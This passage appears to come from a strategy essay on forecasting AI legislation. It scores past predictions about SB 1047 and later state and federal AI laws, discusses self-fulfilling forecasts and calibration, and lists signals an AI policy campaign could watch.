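| SB 1047 becomes law, from the usual veto rate | 85% | No | 0.72 |
| SB 1047 becomes law, market when the forum post appeared | about 50% | No | 0.25 |
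| SB 1047 becomes law, market in late September 2024 | 23% | No | 0.05 |
| California passes an AI safety law in 2025, market in June | 47% | Yes | 0.28 |
| Congress passes a law regulating AI by the end of 2025 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |

The outside view did worst on SB 1047 because it used the wrong comparison. Comparing the bill only with other AI bills could have been even worse, because MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* reports that Newsom signed 18 of them that September. A useful base rate would have counted only bills that large companies and national party leaders opposed, as they did SB 1047.

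Manifold traders were too pessimistic about state AI safety bills in 2025. In June, the market *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* stood at 47 percent, with only a dozen traders, and Newsom signed SB 53 in September. On a related question, traders put the chance of a New York AI safety bill at 24 percent, and Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December. If traders were still thinking of the 2024 veto, they may have underestimated how much milder text would improve a bill's chances.

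The near-perfect score in the last row shows little skill. The 1 percent was forecasters' consensus, with 25 days left, on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, and Congress almost never passes a major law that quickly.

Market prices can also reflect motives other than belief. The commenter who gave a veto a 60 percent chance described their bets as largely an emotional hedge, meaning they would win something if the outcome they feared happened.

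Journalists' judgements from September 2026 are harder to score because they came without numbers. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by 29 September it was unclear whether they could do so before the election. Between those two reports, Basu called agreement on federal regulation "almost unimaginable this year" and said it would probably remain so until early 2029. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators expected none of three pending AI bills to move.

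The pessimists have been right about Congress so far, but a law was unlikely in so short a time either way. The chance of seeing none between mid-September and the end of the year was 99 percent if the monthly chance of a law was 0.2 percent, and 84 percent if it was 5 percent, as in the worked example's openings. The absence of a law is therefore little evidence about whether September was an opening, and no evidence yet about 2029.

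They were less successful with the president. On 28 September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that neither Congress nor Trump seemed likely to act. The White House announced its accord the next day. That judgement is defensible because the accord was voluntary, but a campaign that relied on it would have missed its chance to influence the terms.

The wording of forecasting questions can hide the same kind of change. Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* resolves "yes" only if the government imposes a new safety requirement on private companies in 2026. Traders gave it a 37 percent chance in January and 26 percent in May. Neither Trump's June order nor the September accord seems to qualify, because both are voluntary. Yet in October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026)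 described the government's unpublished framework as a licensing system in all but name. The question could therefore resolve "no" even as the government does something close to what supporters of a safety requirement wanted.

The September pessimism also poorly predicted the drafting of bills. By 4 December, Hashim and colleagues were reporting that politicians' vague statements had become concrete bill text within a few months. A strategist needs separate forecasts for political statements, bill text, executive action and statutes, because these moved at different speeds.

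### When a forecast changes the outcome

A forecast that a law can't pass may help to defeat it. In the worked example, a campaign that believes the chance of passage is 11 percent may decide that drafting is a waste of money, and the chance then stays at 11 percent. If it drafts anyway, the chance is 31 percent. Each forecast is correct for its level of effort. Forecasters can avoid much of this problem by giving two probabilities, one if supporters prepare and one if they don't.

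Politicians' forecasts need particular care because politicians can gain from them. Everett and Gold reported that Kennedy was pessimistic in September but made an exception for his own bill, so his forecast was also an argument for passing it.

Exaggerating a bill's chances is not a solution, because opponents spend more against bills that look likely to pass, and donors who hear every year that victory is close will stop believing it.

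Advocates may also misjudge their chances by accident, because they talk mostly to people who agree to meet them and they want to believe that their work matters. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed experts on European AI policy and had them rate each possible development separately for probability and desirability. Asking for both ratings makes it harder to present a hope as a prediction. Most of the experts expected AI to outpace governments' capacity to regulate it over the next decade, although they considered this very undesirable. They also thought governments were unlikely to restrict larger models much for safety reasons.

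A campaign can check its judgement by writing down the probability of success before every important committee vote, endorsement or meeting, and scoring the predictions afterwards. A few predictions can be enough. Someone who predicts success with 60 percent confidence ten times should see two or fewer successes only about 1 percent of the time, so that result would be strong evidence of overconfidence.

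### What to watch

The thresholds below are judgement calls, and a campaign should set its own before the news arrives.

- **Republican sponsors in the Senate.** If a bill with power to block models has several by mid-2027, move staff from drafting to lobbying for votes. If it has none by the end of 2027, save the licensing text for 2029 and work on audits.
- **The accord's deadlines of 31 December and 31 January.** If a company misses one and nothing happens to it, use that as the case for making audits compulsory. If all six comply, ask Congress to write what they already do into law.
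- **The share of Americans who name AI as the country's most important problem.** If it reaches 5 percent in Gallup's polls, expect an opening and finish any half-written text.
- **An AI incident that kills people or causes billions of dollars in damage.** Publish the text that is ready within days, and don't start a new one.
- **The computing power needed to match last year's best model.** If it falls more than tenfold in a year, stop relying on limits on training and give priority to tracking chips and controlling releases.
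- **The gap between the campaign's forecast and an outsider's.** If it exceeds 20 points, find out why before committing more money.
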